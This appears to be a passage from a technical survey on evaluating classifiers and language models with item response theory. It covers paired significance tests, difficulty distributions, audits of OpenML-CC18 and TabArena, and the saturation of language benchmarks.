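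The curve is steep where the points' difficulties cluster and flat elsewhere, so equal differences in ability become unequal differences in accuracy. Suppose every point has a = 2 and b = −1. Classifiers with abilities of −1.5 and −0.5 then differ by 46 percentage points, while classifiers with abilities of 2 and 3 differ by 0.2, though each pair is exactly one unit apart. Moving the points to b = 2.5 reverses the picture:

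| Benchmark (all points a = 2) | Accuracy at −1.5 and −0.5 | Gap | Accuracy at 2 and 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points at b = −1 | 26.9%, 73.1% | 46.2 | 99.8%, 100.0% | 0.2 |
| All points at b = 2.5 | 0.0%, 0.2% | 0.2 | 26.9%, 73.1% | 46.2 |
| Half at each | 13.5%, 36.7% | 23.2 | 63.3%, 86.5% | 23.2 |

A leaderboard built on the first benchmark would show a large improvement among the weak classifiers and almost no difference between the two strong ones. On 1,000 points, the two strong classifiers would average about 2.5 and 0.3 errors, a difference that one wrong label could hide.

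Whether 46 points "exaggerates" a gap depends on how the gap is measured, and the ability scale is partly a convention. An analyst could stretch the upper half of the scale and redraw every curve to match without changing any predicted answer. The classifiers would stay in the same order, but the two pairs would no longer be equally far apart. No relabelling can change how often two classifiers disagree or which of them is right when they do.

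### Comparing two classifiers on the same points

Two classifiers that take the same test can be compared point by point. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 points, and that every classifier in a pool is right on 800 of them, every classifier is wrong on another 100, and the remaining 100 are contested, with some classifiers right and others wrong. On the contested points, classifier A is right and classifier B wrong on 35, B is right and A wrong on 20, both are right on 25, and both are wrong on 20. A's accuracy is 86.0% and B's is 84.5%.

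The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such data in 1947. If the two classifiers were equally good, each discordant point (one that exactly one of them gets right) would be as likely to favour A as B. The statistic compares the imbalance with the number of discordant points:

(35 − 20)² / (35 + 20) = 225/55 ≈ 4.09

A value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level. This value is borderline because its approximate p-value is 0.043, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.058.

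The formula does not use the 945 points on which A and B agree. Dropping the trivial and impossible points therefore leaves the statistic at 4.09, while the accuracy gap grows from 1.5 to 15 percentage points. The wider gap comes from the same 55 disagreements, although it looks more convincing.

An unpaired test, which treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples of points, behaves differently:

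| Points kept | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Gap | McNemar's statistic | Unpaired statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 86.0% | 84.5% | 1.5 | 4.09 | 0.89 |
| 100 contested | 60.0% | 45.0% | 15.0 | 4.09 | 4.51 |
| 55 discordant | 63.6% | 36.4% | 27.3 | 4.09 | 8.18 |

On the full benchmark, the unpaired test is too conservative. It allows for the chance that one classifier drew easier points than the other, although both answered the same points. This puts the standard error of the gap at 1.6 percentage points, against 0.7 for the paired calculation. On the discordant points alone, the unpaired test greatly overstates significance, because those points were selected for disagreement and every success of A is a failure of B. Its statistic there is always exactly twice McNemar's, so filtering a benchmark to these points and then applying an unpaired test can produce a significant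 difference where McNemar's test would find none.

The gap of 1.5 points is still the right estimate of how much switching from B to A would help a user whose inputs resemble the full benchmark.

Item response theory explains where discordant points come from. In the two-parameter model, the odds that a disagreement favours the stronger of two classifiers, rather than the weaker, are

P₁(1 − P₂) / (P₂(1 − P₁)) = e^(a(θ₁ − θ₂))

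As in the Rasch model, the difficulty cancels. Difficulty affects how often the two classifiers disagree, while discrimination affects how lopsided the disagreements are. If every point in the example has a = 1, the 35 to 20 split implies an ability gap of ln(35/20) ≈ 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.28. Neither number depends on how many trivial points the test set contains.

Two classifiers a small distance δ apart disagree on a share of about 2P(1 − P) of points, and their accuracies differ by about δaP(1 − P). Squaring the accuracy gap and dividing by the disagreement gives δ²a²P(1 − P)/2 per point, or δ²I/2. Apart from chance variation, McNemar's statistic on n similar points therefore grows as nδ²I/2. With 800 matched points, a = 1 and δ = 0.2, the statistic is 4, which agrees with the gap of two standard errors calculated from the information.

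Very hard multiple-choice points can hide a real difference between two classifiers in a paired test, because both classifiers guess. Both get very easy points right, so those points don't affect the test. When both guess on a four-option question, exactly one of them is right 37.5% of the time. Adding 100 such questions to the example would add about 38 discordant points. If these split evenly, the statistic would fall from 4.09 to 225/93 ≈ 2.42.

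### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, generalise the idea behind the test characteristic curve. They assign every test point a difficulty z between 0 and 1 and write s(z) for a model's expected performance at that difficulty. A benchmark's score is then the average of s over the difficulties of its test points. The gap between two models' scores is the average, over the same points, of Δ(z), the difference between their curves. By choosing the test points, the benchmark's builder sets how much weight each difficulty gets, usually without meaning to.

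A user may care about a different mix of difficulties, called the target. Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points would have to move along the difficulty axis to match the target. For four points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 and a uniform target between 0 and 1, the matching positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the average move is about 0.24.

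Their theorem on mismatch says that

|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target| ≤ L × Wasserstein distance

where L is the fastest rate at which Δ changes with difficulty. The proof takes a few lines. Moving a point by some distance changes Δ there by at most L times that distance, and averaging over all the moves gives the bound. If the gap under the target is larger than the bound, the benchmark must rank the two models in the same order as the target would.

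The paper gives no values of L, but one can be calculated from the Rasch model. If two models have abilities 0 and 1 and the difficulties run from −2.5 to 2.5, L is about 0.46. A Wasserstein distance of 0.10, which 10 of the 25 benchmarks in the paper's survey reach or exceed, then distorts the accuracy gap between the models by at most 4.6 percentage points. The gap under a uniform target is about 17 points, so a distortion of that size would not change which model ranks higher.

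The ranking guarantee has limited use because Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the Rasch model, plus a fixed guessing rate for multiple-choice questions. Under that model, the stronger of two classifiers has the higher chance of success at every difficulty, so Δ never changes sign and no choice of points can reverse the expected order. A reversal requires the classifiers' success curves to cross, for example when one classifier is more accurate on easy points and the other on hard ones. The risk that the theorem bounds therefore arises only where the model used to estimate difficulty is wrong.

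### The case for a uniform target

If a user has no particular mix of difficulties in mind, Sun and colleagues propose weighting all difficulties equally. They justify this with a game in which the evaluator picks the weights, and then an adversary decides where on the difficulty axis the gap falls, keeping its average over the whole axis fixed. The evaluator tries to preserve as much of the gap as possible in the worst case.

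Suppose the axis is divided into four bands, and classifier A beats classifier B by 40 points in one unknown band and ties in the others, so the average gap is 10 points. Equal weights always give a gap of 10. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 16 if the advantage lies in the heaviest band and 4 if it lies in the lightest. Under any uneven weighting, an adversary can put the advantage in a band weighted below 0.25, which makes the measured gap less than 10. Sun and colleagues prove that the uniform distribution is the only one that preserves the whole average gap in the worst case, and they present it as a default rather than a universal optimum.

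Their adversary is much stronger than the one in this example because it may set the difference anywhere from −100 to +100 points, with jumps. Against the uneven weights above, it could turn an average lead of 10 points into a deficit of 28 by making A perfect and B fail completely on part of the axis, and the reverse on the rest. No real pair of classifiers looks like this, and the jumps violate the smoothness that the mismatch theorem requires.

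Whether difficulties are "uniform" also depends on the scale. Spreading points evenly over Rasch difficulty is different from spreading them evenly over proportion correct, and either would count as neutral under the theorem. Sun and colleagues fix the scale by setting the easiest point to 0 and the hardest to 1, so it depends entirely on the two most extreme points. For example, five points with difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 are evenly spaced, with gaps of 0.25 after rescaling. Adding a sixth point at difficulty 5 shrinks those gaps to 0.08 and leaves a gap of 0.67 between the two hardest points.

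Sun and colleagues tested the uniform target on eight mathematics benchmarks and twelve models. They pruned each benchmark to bring its difficulties closer to uniform, then compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by average score on the other seven. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while random pruning to the same size gave 0.895. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, which went from 0.601 to 0.790. The average for the other seven rose from 0.932 to 0.950, and three of those did not change. One of the three was OlympiadBench, even though pruning had reduced its Wasserstein distance from 0.064 to 0.008. The results support evening out a badly skewed benchmark, but they are weak evidence that exact uniformity matters.

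### Empty intervals and undetectable progress

The last theorem concerns a model that improves during training by at least some fixed amount, but only on an interval of difficulties of width w. If the largest empty interval on the benchmark is at least that wide, the improvement may fall between two neighbouring points. The model then answers every point as before, and no statistical test can detect the change more often than its false-alarm rate. If w exceeds the largest empty interval, the improvement must cover at least one point, and enough repeated runs of that point will reveal it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the largest empty interval is the exact limit of a benchmark's resolution, and their method, BenchFill, generates new questions to fill such intervals.

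The proof requires many runs of each question. Its test raises an alarm when the gain on any single question exceeds √(2 ln(n/α)/k), where n is the number of questions, α the false-alarm rate and k the number of runs of each question before and after training. With 30 questions, 32 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is a gain of 63 percentage points on one question. For a gain of 20 points, the guarantee holds only above about 320 runs. A better test would need fewer runs, but detecting small local gains with 30 questions would still take many.

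The impossibility half relies on a step-shaped gain, large inside the interval and zero just outside it. Under the Rasch model, a gain in ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty. Suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 1 on a benchmark with no test points of difficulty between −0.5 and 1.5. Its chance of success rises most in the middle of this interval, by 24 percentage points, but still rises by 20 at each edge. With a discrimination of a = 5, the rise would be 85 percentage points in the middle and 8 at the edges. How much of a gain an empty interval hides therefore depends on discrimination, which the Rasch fit assumes is the same for all test points.

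The rescaling also leaves out any difficulty beyond the hardest point, a range that matters for the strongest models. Because the hardest point always sits at 1, a benchmark can have no large gaps on the rescaled axis and still contain nothing difficult enough for those models.

### Whether difficulty is enough

All the theorems treat points of equal difficulty as interchangeable, because s depends only on z. Differences in discrimination are enough to violate this assumption. A classifier whose ability is one unit above a point's difficulty gets the point right 62% of the time if its discrimination is a = 0.5, and 88% of the time if a = 2.

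Sun and colleagues checked the assumption in several ways, including by counting inversions, cases in which a model did worse on an easier question than on a harder one. The inversion rate ranged from 6% to 29% across the 25 benchmarks, under the paper's limit of 30%, and was highest on a set of logic puzzles. Each model answered each question only four times, so some inversions occur by chance and the rate overstates the real violations. But a benchmark could also stay under 30% when the order of difficulty really does differ considerably between models.

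Sun and colleagues also compared the Rasch model with the two-parameter model by the Bayesian information criterion, which favors better fit and penalizes extra parameters. The Rasch model scored better on 21 benchmarks. This supports using the simpler model with this much data, but it is poor evidence that the points discriminate equally. Most of the fits used twelve tested models, too few to estimate the slope of any one point well, and the criterion penalizes the two-parameter model for each slope it adds. The two-parameter model scored better on the other four benchmarks, but Sun and colleagues set it aside because of sampling problems, which were severe on Gaokao2023en and fairly mild on the other three.

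Their models with two or three kinds of ability mostly failed to converge: separate runs of the sampler settled on different answers. They correctly conclude that the data do not support stable estimates of this kind, but this does not show that one ability is enough. As *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (2026) explains, rotating the axes of a normally distributed set of abilities leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so separate runs may disagree only because they found different rotations of one solution. Hofmann and colleagues provide better evidence for a single ability. They had 102 models to fit and found that multidimensional versions worked worse than one ability per benchmark.

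Repeated runs help less than the theory predicts if difficulty alone does not determine a model's success rate on a question. A finite-sample version of the mismatch theorem adds an error term of √(2 ln(2/δ)/(nk)) for n questions run k times each, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. This term is the same for 30 questions run 32 times each as for 960 questions run once. Rerunning a question helps estimate a model's success rate on that question, but the same model can have different success rates on two questions of equal difficulty, and only adding questions averages out that variation.

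The theorem on empty intervals also holds only in part when factors other than difficulty affect performance. An improvement at difficulties where the benchmark has no points still goes undetected, but denser points no longer guarantee that an improvement will be detected. For example, a mathematics benchmark may have points at every difficulty but only algebra problems in the middle of the range. A model that has learned to solve geometry problems of middling difficulty would then show no gain in that range, and the size of the largest empty interval would not indicate the problem.

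## Audits of tabular classification benchmarks

Applying the mathematics of the previous section to a real benchmark requires estimates of the difficulty and discrimination of its test points. Researchers first made these estimates for tabular data, where each example is a row in a table, such as a patient's record, and the classifier predicts one column from the others. Many classifiers train on a small table in seconds, so training a pool of more than a hundred is practical.

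In 2019 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues extended their earlier experiment to twelve real datasets and one artificial one, using 128 classifiers from 11 families. Of the common logistic models they compared, the three-parameter model gave the most consistent results. They also drew classifier characteristic curves, which show how often a classifier succeeds on points of different difficulty. If two classifiers' curves cross, a benchmark's mix of difficulties can decide which one ranks higher. As with the simpler measures, all these results depend on the pool of classifiers, which matters a great deal for the larger audits that followed.

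### The OpenML-CC18 audits

OpenML is an online repository where researchers share datasets and results. Its curated suite OpenML-CC18 contains 72 classification datasets with 500 to 100,000 examples each. The suite's builders removed some of the easiest candidates by rejecting any dataset that a single column could classify perfectly, or on which a decision tree reached 100% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation.

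Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding machine learning benchmarks*, audited the suite point by point, and extended the work in 2021 and 2025. For each dataset they held out 30% of the examples as test points, up to a maximum of 500. Their pool had 139 members:

- 120 neural networks that differed only in depth, from 1 layer to 120
- 12 standard classifiers: two naive Bayes models, four nearest-neighbour models, a decision tree, three random forests, a support vector machine and a neural network
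- the seven artificial classifiers described earlier

They left out 11 datasets with more than 30,000 examples because the runs would have taken too long. They also dropped pc4, the dataset that ltm could not fit, and fitted the three-parameter model to the remaining 60 datasets.

A point is customarily called difficult if b is above 1 and very discriminating if a is above 0.75. By these cut-offs, more than half the points were difficult in only seven of the 60 datasets, and fewer than 27% were difficult in 49. The datasets did much better on discrimination. At least 80% of the points were very discriminating in 31 datasets, and the share fell below half in only 15.

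The most discriminating datasets also tended to be the easiest. In 2025 Cardoso and colleagues published the average difficulty and discrimination of every dataset. Averaging the values in their table gives a mean discrimination of −0.6 for the ten hardest datasets and 12.8 for the ten easiest. (Their text gives −2.44 and 20.09, which doesn't match the table but shows the same pattern.) A few extreme values skew these means, but the medians, about 0 and 6.7, also show the pattern. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the easy datasets are good for telling good classifiers from bad ones, while the hard datasets separate classifiers poorly.

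### How many of the datasets are hard?

The papers give several different answers to this question, because they count different things:

| Reported share | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 11.67%, also rounded to 10% and 12% | 7 of 60 datasets in which more than half the points have b above 1 |
| 16.66%, given as 15% in the 2025 abstract | 10 of 60 datasets whose average b is above 0 |
| 3.33% | 2 of 60 datasets whose average b is above 1 |
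| 15.93% | the average share of points with b above 1, across the 60 datasets |

The 2020 paper also says at one point that 12% of the *instances* are difficult. This seems to be a mistake, since 11.67% is a share of datasets and the average share of difficult points is nearly 16%.

The 2025 threshold is also very lenient. An average difficulty of 0 only means that a typical point's difficulty equals the average ability of the classifiers in the pool. The dataset cylinder-bands, with an average of 0.034, counts as "truly challenging" under this rule. So the 15% is not an update of the 10%, and the suite did not get harder between 2021 and 2025.

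A more serious problem with the list of hard datasets is that some of their scales may be reversed. Five of the 60 datasets (jm1, blood-transfusion-service-center, ilpd, madelon and cylinder-bands) have negative average discrimination, and all five are among the ten hardest. A reversed scale, already suspected for ilpd, would produce this pattern because it flips the signs of both difficulty and discrimination. On jm1, the best classifiers also got the worst scores. If all five scales are reversed, the corrected average difficulties of these datasets lie between −0.66 and −0.03, and only five of the 60 datasets have an average difficulty above 0.

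The results for optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, suggest the same problem. In 2020 it was one of the three datasets with the largest share of difficult points, so more than half its points had b above 1. In the 2025 table its average difficulty is −1.45. If both were true in a single fit, the remaining points would need an average difficulty below −3.9, far below the ability of almost any classifier in a normally distributed pool. More likely, the scale was reversed in one of the fits. Anyone using these rankings to choose hard datasets should first check that the always-right classifier ranks highest among the classifiers.

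### Who the easy points separate

Cardoso and colleagues explain the link between easiness and discrimination by saying that skilled classifiers get easy points right while unskilled ones may miss them. This explanation is plausible, but its usefulness depends on which classifiers are unskilled.

Neural networks that differ only in depth make up 86% of the pool. A plain network with dozens of layers is hard to train because the signal that corrects its early layers can fade or grow too large as it passes back through the later ones. Such a network often gives the same answer to every input.

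Suppose the 60 deepest networks fail in this way and always choose the most common class. Then 43% of the pool would misclassify a point from a rarer class that every working classifier gets right. The point's item characteristic curve would be very steep, and the audit would rate the point as highly discriminating and moderately difficult. But the point could not help anyone choose between a random forest and a support vector machine, since both get it right.

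The estimated difficulties suggest a similar problem at the easy end. In the easiest third of the datasets, the average difficulty ranges from about −1.5 to −2.7. If abilities follow a normal distribution, only about 4.5% of the pool lies below −1.7. That is six classifiers out of 139, the same as the number of artificial classifiers that are weak by design (all except the always-right one). If the fit included their answers, some of the most "discriminating" datasets may mainly separate real classifiers from deliberately bad ones.

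The evidence on failed networks is mixed. In 2021 Cardoso and colleagues expected unbalanced datasets to be the hardest, and were surprised to find that the datasets with the largest majority classes were among the most discriminating. Networks that always predict the majority class would produce this result. But across all 60 datasets in the 2025 paper, the correlation between the size of the majority class and average discrimination is only 0.05. Dropping every network that gives a single answer throughout and fitting the model again would test this explanation directly.

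The easy datasets are still useful for catching broken classifiers, and a beginner choosing among default settings may need just that. But the label "very discriminating" in these audits is weak evidence about comparisons between classifiers that all work, which are the comparisons most researchers care about.

### Ranking classifiers with Glicko-2

To combine results across datasets, Cardoso and colleagues ran a tournament using Glicko-2, a rating system Mark Glickman developed for chess players. Every classifier starts with a rating of 1500 and a large uncertainty (the rating deviation). Each dataset is one round, in which every classifier plays every other. The classifier with the higher true score (its predicted number of correct answers) gets 1 point, and a tie gives each side half a point. The system updates all the ratings after each round and carries them into the next. Beating a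 highly rated opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. A range of two deviations on either side of the final rating is meant to contain the classifier's true strength 95% of the time.

The 2021 paper repeated the tournament on smaller sets of datasets. Half of each set consisted of the datasets with the largest share of difficult points, and half of those with the largest share of very discriminating points. In the table, "baseline" means the best of the six weak artificial classifiers:

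| Datasets kept | Difficult points (average) | Very discriminating points (average) | Neural network | Random forest | Weakest real classifier's lead over baseline | Always-right classifier's lead over best real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (all) | 15.9% | 67.1% | 1719 | 1627 | 35 | 14 |
| 42 (70%) | 20.4% | 65.2% | 1643 | 1672 | 155 | 18 |
| 30 (50%) | 25.2% | 62.1% | 1655 | 1678 | 133 | 46 |
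| 18 (30%) | 33.0% | 58.5% | 1698 | 1735 | 179 | 114 |

Ratings in this system work roughly as in the older Elo system, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 35-point lead therefore corresponds to winning about 55% of the time, and a 155-point lead to about 71%. Cardoso and colleagues attribute the wider margin to the greater discriminating power of the datasets they kept, but by their figures the average share of very discriminating points fell slightly, from 67.1% to 65.2%.

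The ranking on the full suite has two anomalies. The classifier that always picks the rarest class got a rating of 1423 and the one that always picks the most common class got 1301, although the first can never be more accurate than the second. The always-right classifier should win every round, but it finished only 14 points ahead of the neural network. Datasets with negative discrimination would cause both anomalies, because weaker classifiers get higher true scores on them. The small margin of 35 points may therefore be due more to faulty rounds on these datasets than to an excess of easy points.

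The change of leader is also uncertain. Random forest beat the neural network on all three subsets, and Cardoso and colleagues concluded that it has the greatest "innate ability". But it led by 29, 23 and 37 points, and each rating had a deviation of about 30, so each lead is smaller than one standard error of the difference. The three subsets also overlap, so the results are not independent.

On the full suite, the neural network's lead of 92 points is about two standard errors, but the paper's Nemenyi test found no significant difference among the top three real classifiers (the neural network and two of the random forests). A Nemenyi test compares every pair of classifiers after a Friedman test has shown that some of them differ. The Friedman test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁹, but it assumes independent rounds. The data were presumably the successive ratings after each dataset, since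 a single final rating per classifier would leave nothing to test. Each of those ratings builds on the one before, so the p-value can't be taken at face value.

The order changed a great deal further down the table. The nearest-neighbour model with eight neighbours came last of the twelve real classifiers on the full suite of 60 datasets but fifth on the 42-dataset subset. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.56.

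Cardoso and colleagues preferred the 50% subset, partly because its ranking was closest to what they expected, with the artificial classifiers in the right order and related classifiers close together. Checking the order of the artificial classifiers is reasonable, but judging a subset by expectations about the real ones is circular if the aim is to find out which of them is best.

The 2025 paper shows that even the order of the rounds matters. With the same 60 datasets and 12 classifiers, Cardoso and colleagues ran one tournament from the least to the most discriminating dataset and another from the easiest to the hardest:

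| Classifier | Rating, discrimination rising | Rating, difficulty rising |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1799 | 1629 |
| Support vector machine | 1734 | 1708 |
| Neural network | 1700 | 1611 |
| Random forest | 1697 | 1709 |
| Always wrong | 1064 | 1291 |

In the second tournament, the always-right classifier led until the last rounds and then fell to third, because the datasets with negative discrimination came at the end. Glicko-2 gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their strength changes over the years. A classifier with fixed settings doesn't change between datasets, so there is no reason for its last results to count more than its first.

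Cardoso and colleagues also split the suite by how much difficulty varied within each dataset. On the 30 datasets with the least variation, random forest led the real classifiers. On the 30 with the most, the support vector machine led and the always-right classifier came sixth. Across the published tournaments, the best real classifier has been the neural network, random forest or the support vector machine, depending on the datasets and their order. Averaging each classifier's rank over the datasets would at least have removed the effect of order.

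### Treating whole datasets as test points

Pereira and colleagues treated each of 509 classification datasets, rather than each test point, as an item, and estimated its difficulty and discrimination from the performance of 95 classifiers. A classifier gets a high ability score if it does well on the hard datasets. Treating datasets as items puts them all on one scale, whereas Cardoso and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each dataset and needed a tournament to combine them.

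Pereira and colleagues then trained a regression model to predict the difficulty and discrimination of a new dataset from measures of its complexity. If the predictions hold up, a benchmark builder can screen a candidate dataset without running all 95 classifiers on it. They also proposed two benchmarks of 30 datasets each, one chosen for diversity and the other for greater difficulty, as an alternative to picking datasets from public repositories more or less at random.

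The difficult set should be better for comparing strong classifiers, and the diverse set for comparing classifiers of mixed ability. Choosing either set reveals little about the individual points in a dataset. A dataset can discriminate well because of 50 contested points among 950 trivial ones, and the dataset-level estimate would not show this.

### How TabArena excludes easy datasets

Most builders of tabular benchmarks choose datasets by exclusion rules rather than item response theory. The most thorough recent example is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which its maintainers plan to keep updating. It kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarking studies, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. It kept only nine of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18.

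TabArena excludes a dataset as trivial if at least one model consistently achieves perfect performance or if several models tie for exactly the same highest performance. After applying all their other criteria, Erickson and colleagues found no trivial datasets left to remove, so the rule had no effect on the rankings. This doesn't show that trivial datasets are rare in the wider collection, because the curators stopped checking a dataset as soon as they found one reason to exclude it. Some of the 1,002 datasets they rejected for other reasons, such as being too small, may also have been trivial.

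Erickson and colleagues removed duplicates, datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, images and text converted into tables, artificially generated data, and datasets with quality or licensing problems. They also removed datasets for which a random split into training and test examples is inappropriate, for example because the rows are ordered in time. This criterion excluded 68 of the 119 datasets that met all the others.

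These criteria select for realism but show little sign of also selecting for difficulty. Eight of the nine surviving OpenML-CC18 datasets appear by name in the 2025 table of difficulties. Their average difficulty is −0.80, compared with about −0.9 for all 60 datasets. The eight include jm1 and blood-transfusion-service-center, two of the five datasets with negative average discrimination, which Cardoso and colleagues would keep out of a benchmark. Two people who inspected the datasets by hand found no reason to reject either one, although the statistical audit had flagged both. This fits the suspicion that the audit's scale was reversed. The comparison is rough, because Erickson and colleagues found that datasets with the same name often differ between benchmarks.

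A rule against trivial datasets also does little to remove trivial points. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 test points, every model gets the same 950 right, and the three best models miss 3, 5 and 8 of the other 50. No model is perfect and no two tie, so the dataset passes the rule. OpenML-CC18 had similar rules, yet in most of its datasets the large majority of points fell below the cut-off for difficulty.

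TabArena's scoring makes this less of a problem than it would be for accuracy. For two-class problems it uses ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. For more classes it uses log loss, which penalizes a model for giving the correct class a low probability. Under log loss, a point that two models both classify correctly can still affect the difference between their scores, because one may be more confident than the other.

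The top models on TabArena's leaderboard are still hard to separate. TabArena uses Elo ratings based on which model does better on each dataset. In the version that includes every model, the top three are two neural networks, RealMLP (1569) and TabM (1552), and LightGBM (1532), which combines many decision trees. Their 95% intervals overlap, and RealMLP's 37-point lead over LightGBM means it should win on about 55% of datasets. Significance tests also found no significant differences within a group of top models, which always included at least one neural network and one tree-based model. Because Elo ignores the size of each win, a tiny lead on a nearly saturated dataset counts as much as a large lead on a hard one, which adds noise to these comparisons.

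Other choices changed the rankings far more than the rule on trivial datasets did. When Erickson and colleagues tuned each model's settings but used only the best version, CatBoost, another tree-based method, came first. When they combined several tuned versions of each model, RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM overtook it. TabPFNv2, a neural network pretrained for small tables, led by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its size limits. On the full leaderboard, which substitutes a default random forest's results on the other 18, it came seventh of 16 models.

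Erickson and colleagues save every model's predictions on the test points, which is enough to build response matrices for the 38 classification datasets and audit them point by point. The pool contains many kinds of well-tuned classifiers, rather than mostly deeper and deeper versions of the same network.

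## Audits of language benchmarks

Auditors of tabular benchmarks trained their own classifiers, many of which nobody would deploy. Auditors of language benchmarks mostly test models that companies and research groups have already released, so their pools look more like a real leaderboard. Sun and colleagues trace the use of item response theory to evaluate language systems to work by Lalor, Wu and Yu in 2016. In 2021, *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*, by Rodriguez and colleagues, extended the approach to leaderboards, and *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, by Vania and colleagues, extended it to the choice of test sets. Later audits still use the second paper's measure of headroom, meaning the room that a test point leaves for models better than the current best.

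### Twelve models on eleven benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues fitted the four-parameter model to twelve models' answers to 41,871 test points from eleven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and so count as classification: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-C (school science questions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). These four contain 59% of the points. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) mixes formats, and the other six require a free answer or a working program.

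The same twelve models answered everything, so a single fit puts all eleven benchmarks on one scale. Zhou and colleagues averaged each property over a benchmark's points and ranked the averages:

| Benchmark | Format | Difficulty (1 = hardest) | Discrimination (1 = steepest) | Ceiling d (1 = highest) | Headroom (1 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | Free answer | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Free answer | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
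| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 3 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| MATH | Free answer | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| MBPP | Program | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| BBH | Mixed | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| HumanEval | Program | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| GSM8K | Free answer | 8 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 10 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| ARC-C | Multiple choice | 11 | 8 | 1 | 10 |

The three easiest benchmarks are all multiple-choice. GPQA Diamond is the only classification benchmark near the hard end.

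As noted earlier, the best models' abilities are about two units or more above the difficulty of even the hardest points. A model two units above a point's difficulty gets it right 88% of the time if a = 1 and the ceiling d is 1. If strong models do worse than that on a benchmark, the four-parameter formula can fit their results only with a flatter curve or a d below 1.

When all the strong models in a small pool miss a question, the fit can give the question a high difficulty or a low ceiling, and twelve answers are too few to tell these apart. The ranks suggest that the fit gave some of these questions low ceilings. The three hardest benchmarks have the three lowest ceilings, and two of them also have the flattest curves. Across all eleven benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between difficulty and ceiling is −0.95. So the claim that benchmarks contain almost nothing difficult enough for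 the best models partly reflects how the fit divided the errors between difficulty and ceiling.

Zhou and colleagues attribute low ceilings to flawed questions, such as vague or underspecified ones. Some questions may well be flawed, but GPQA Diamond, which has the second-lowest average ceiling, has a low ceiling more because its questions are too hard for this pool of models. Akhtar and colleagues list a later model, Grok 4, at 87.7% on it, so a strong enough model can answer most of its questions.

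The link between difficulty and ceiling also weakens the audit's overall ranking, which adds up six ranks per benchmark, the four in the table plus those for guessing and Fisher information. Since high difficulty and a high ceiling both count as good, their ranks nearly cancel, summing to between 11 and 14 for every benchmark. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no benchmark does well on every measure, but hardly any benchmark could do well on both difficulty and ceiling.

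### What headroom measures

The headroom of a test point is the slope of its item characteristic curve at the ability of the best model in the pool:

headroom = a(d − c) σ(1 − σ), where σ = σ(a(θ_best − b))

A large headroom means that a slightly better model would have a noticeably higher chance of success. If the best model has an ability of 3, and we ignore guessing and the ceiling, a point with b = 1 and a = 1 has a headroom of 0.105. Raising a to 3 lowers the headroom to 0.007, because a steeper curve levels off sooner. MATH has the steepest curves of the eleven benchmarks and MMLU has some of the flattest, which may explain why MMLU ranks fifth for headroom and MATH ranks seventh, even though MATH is harder and MMLU is one of the easiest benchmarks in the audit.

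Headroom does not distinguish points that are too easy from points that are too hard. For the best model, a point with a = 1 and b = 0 has a headroom of 0.045, and so does a point with a = 1 and b = 6. The model nearly always gets the first right and the second wrong. Low headroom is evidence of saturation only if the point is easy. If the point is too hard, low headroom means that the next model will probably fail too, although a much better one might not. Zhou and colleagues found low headroom on most benchmarks and interpreted it as widespread saturation. That interpretation is reasonable for GSM8K and ARC-C, which rank at the bottom for headroom and are easy.

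### Agreement with human preferences

Another comparison in the same paper is more relevant to how easy points affect rankings. Zhou and colleagues ranked the models by their results on all 41,871 points and compared this with a ranking from two "arenas", websites that rate models by people's judgments of their answers. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.64 with the weak models and 0.24 without them.

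The exact values, 0.6444 and 0.2381, are 29/45 and 5/21, which fit ten models (45 pairs) and seven models (21 pairs). If those are the model counts, the benchmarks and the arenas agree on the order of 37 of the 45 pairs, and on 13 of the 21 when only strong models remain. Both counts leave eight disagreements, so all eight are between strong models, and both rankings order the 24 pairs that include a weak model the same way.

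The variance of the models' scores supports the same conclusion. It fell from 0.0434 to 0.0010 when the weak models were excluded, which corresponds to a drop in standard deviation from about 21 percentage points to 3. The strong models scored far above the weak ones but very close to each other. The benchmarks agreed with the arenas in 13 of 21 comparisons, which is not much better than chance. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks order the strong models wrongly, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

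### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Benchmark builders often respond to saturation by releasing a harder successor. MMLU-Pro, for instance, added more wrong options and expert review to make MMLU harder and less noisy. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used its OpenEval archive to examine how well this had worked. It compared the answers of 66 models from before November 2023 to 567 MMLU questions with the answers of 72 models from after June 2024 to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. It used two simple measures, proportion correct for difficulty and item-rest correlation for discrimination.

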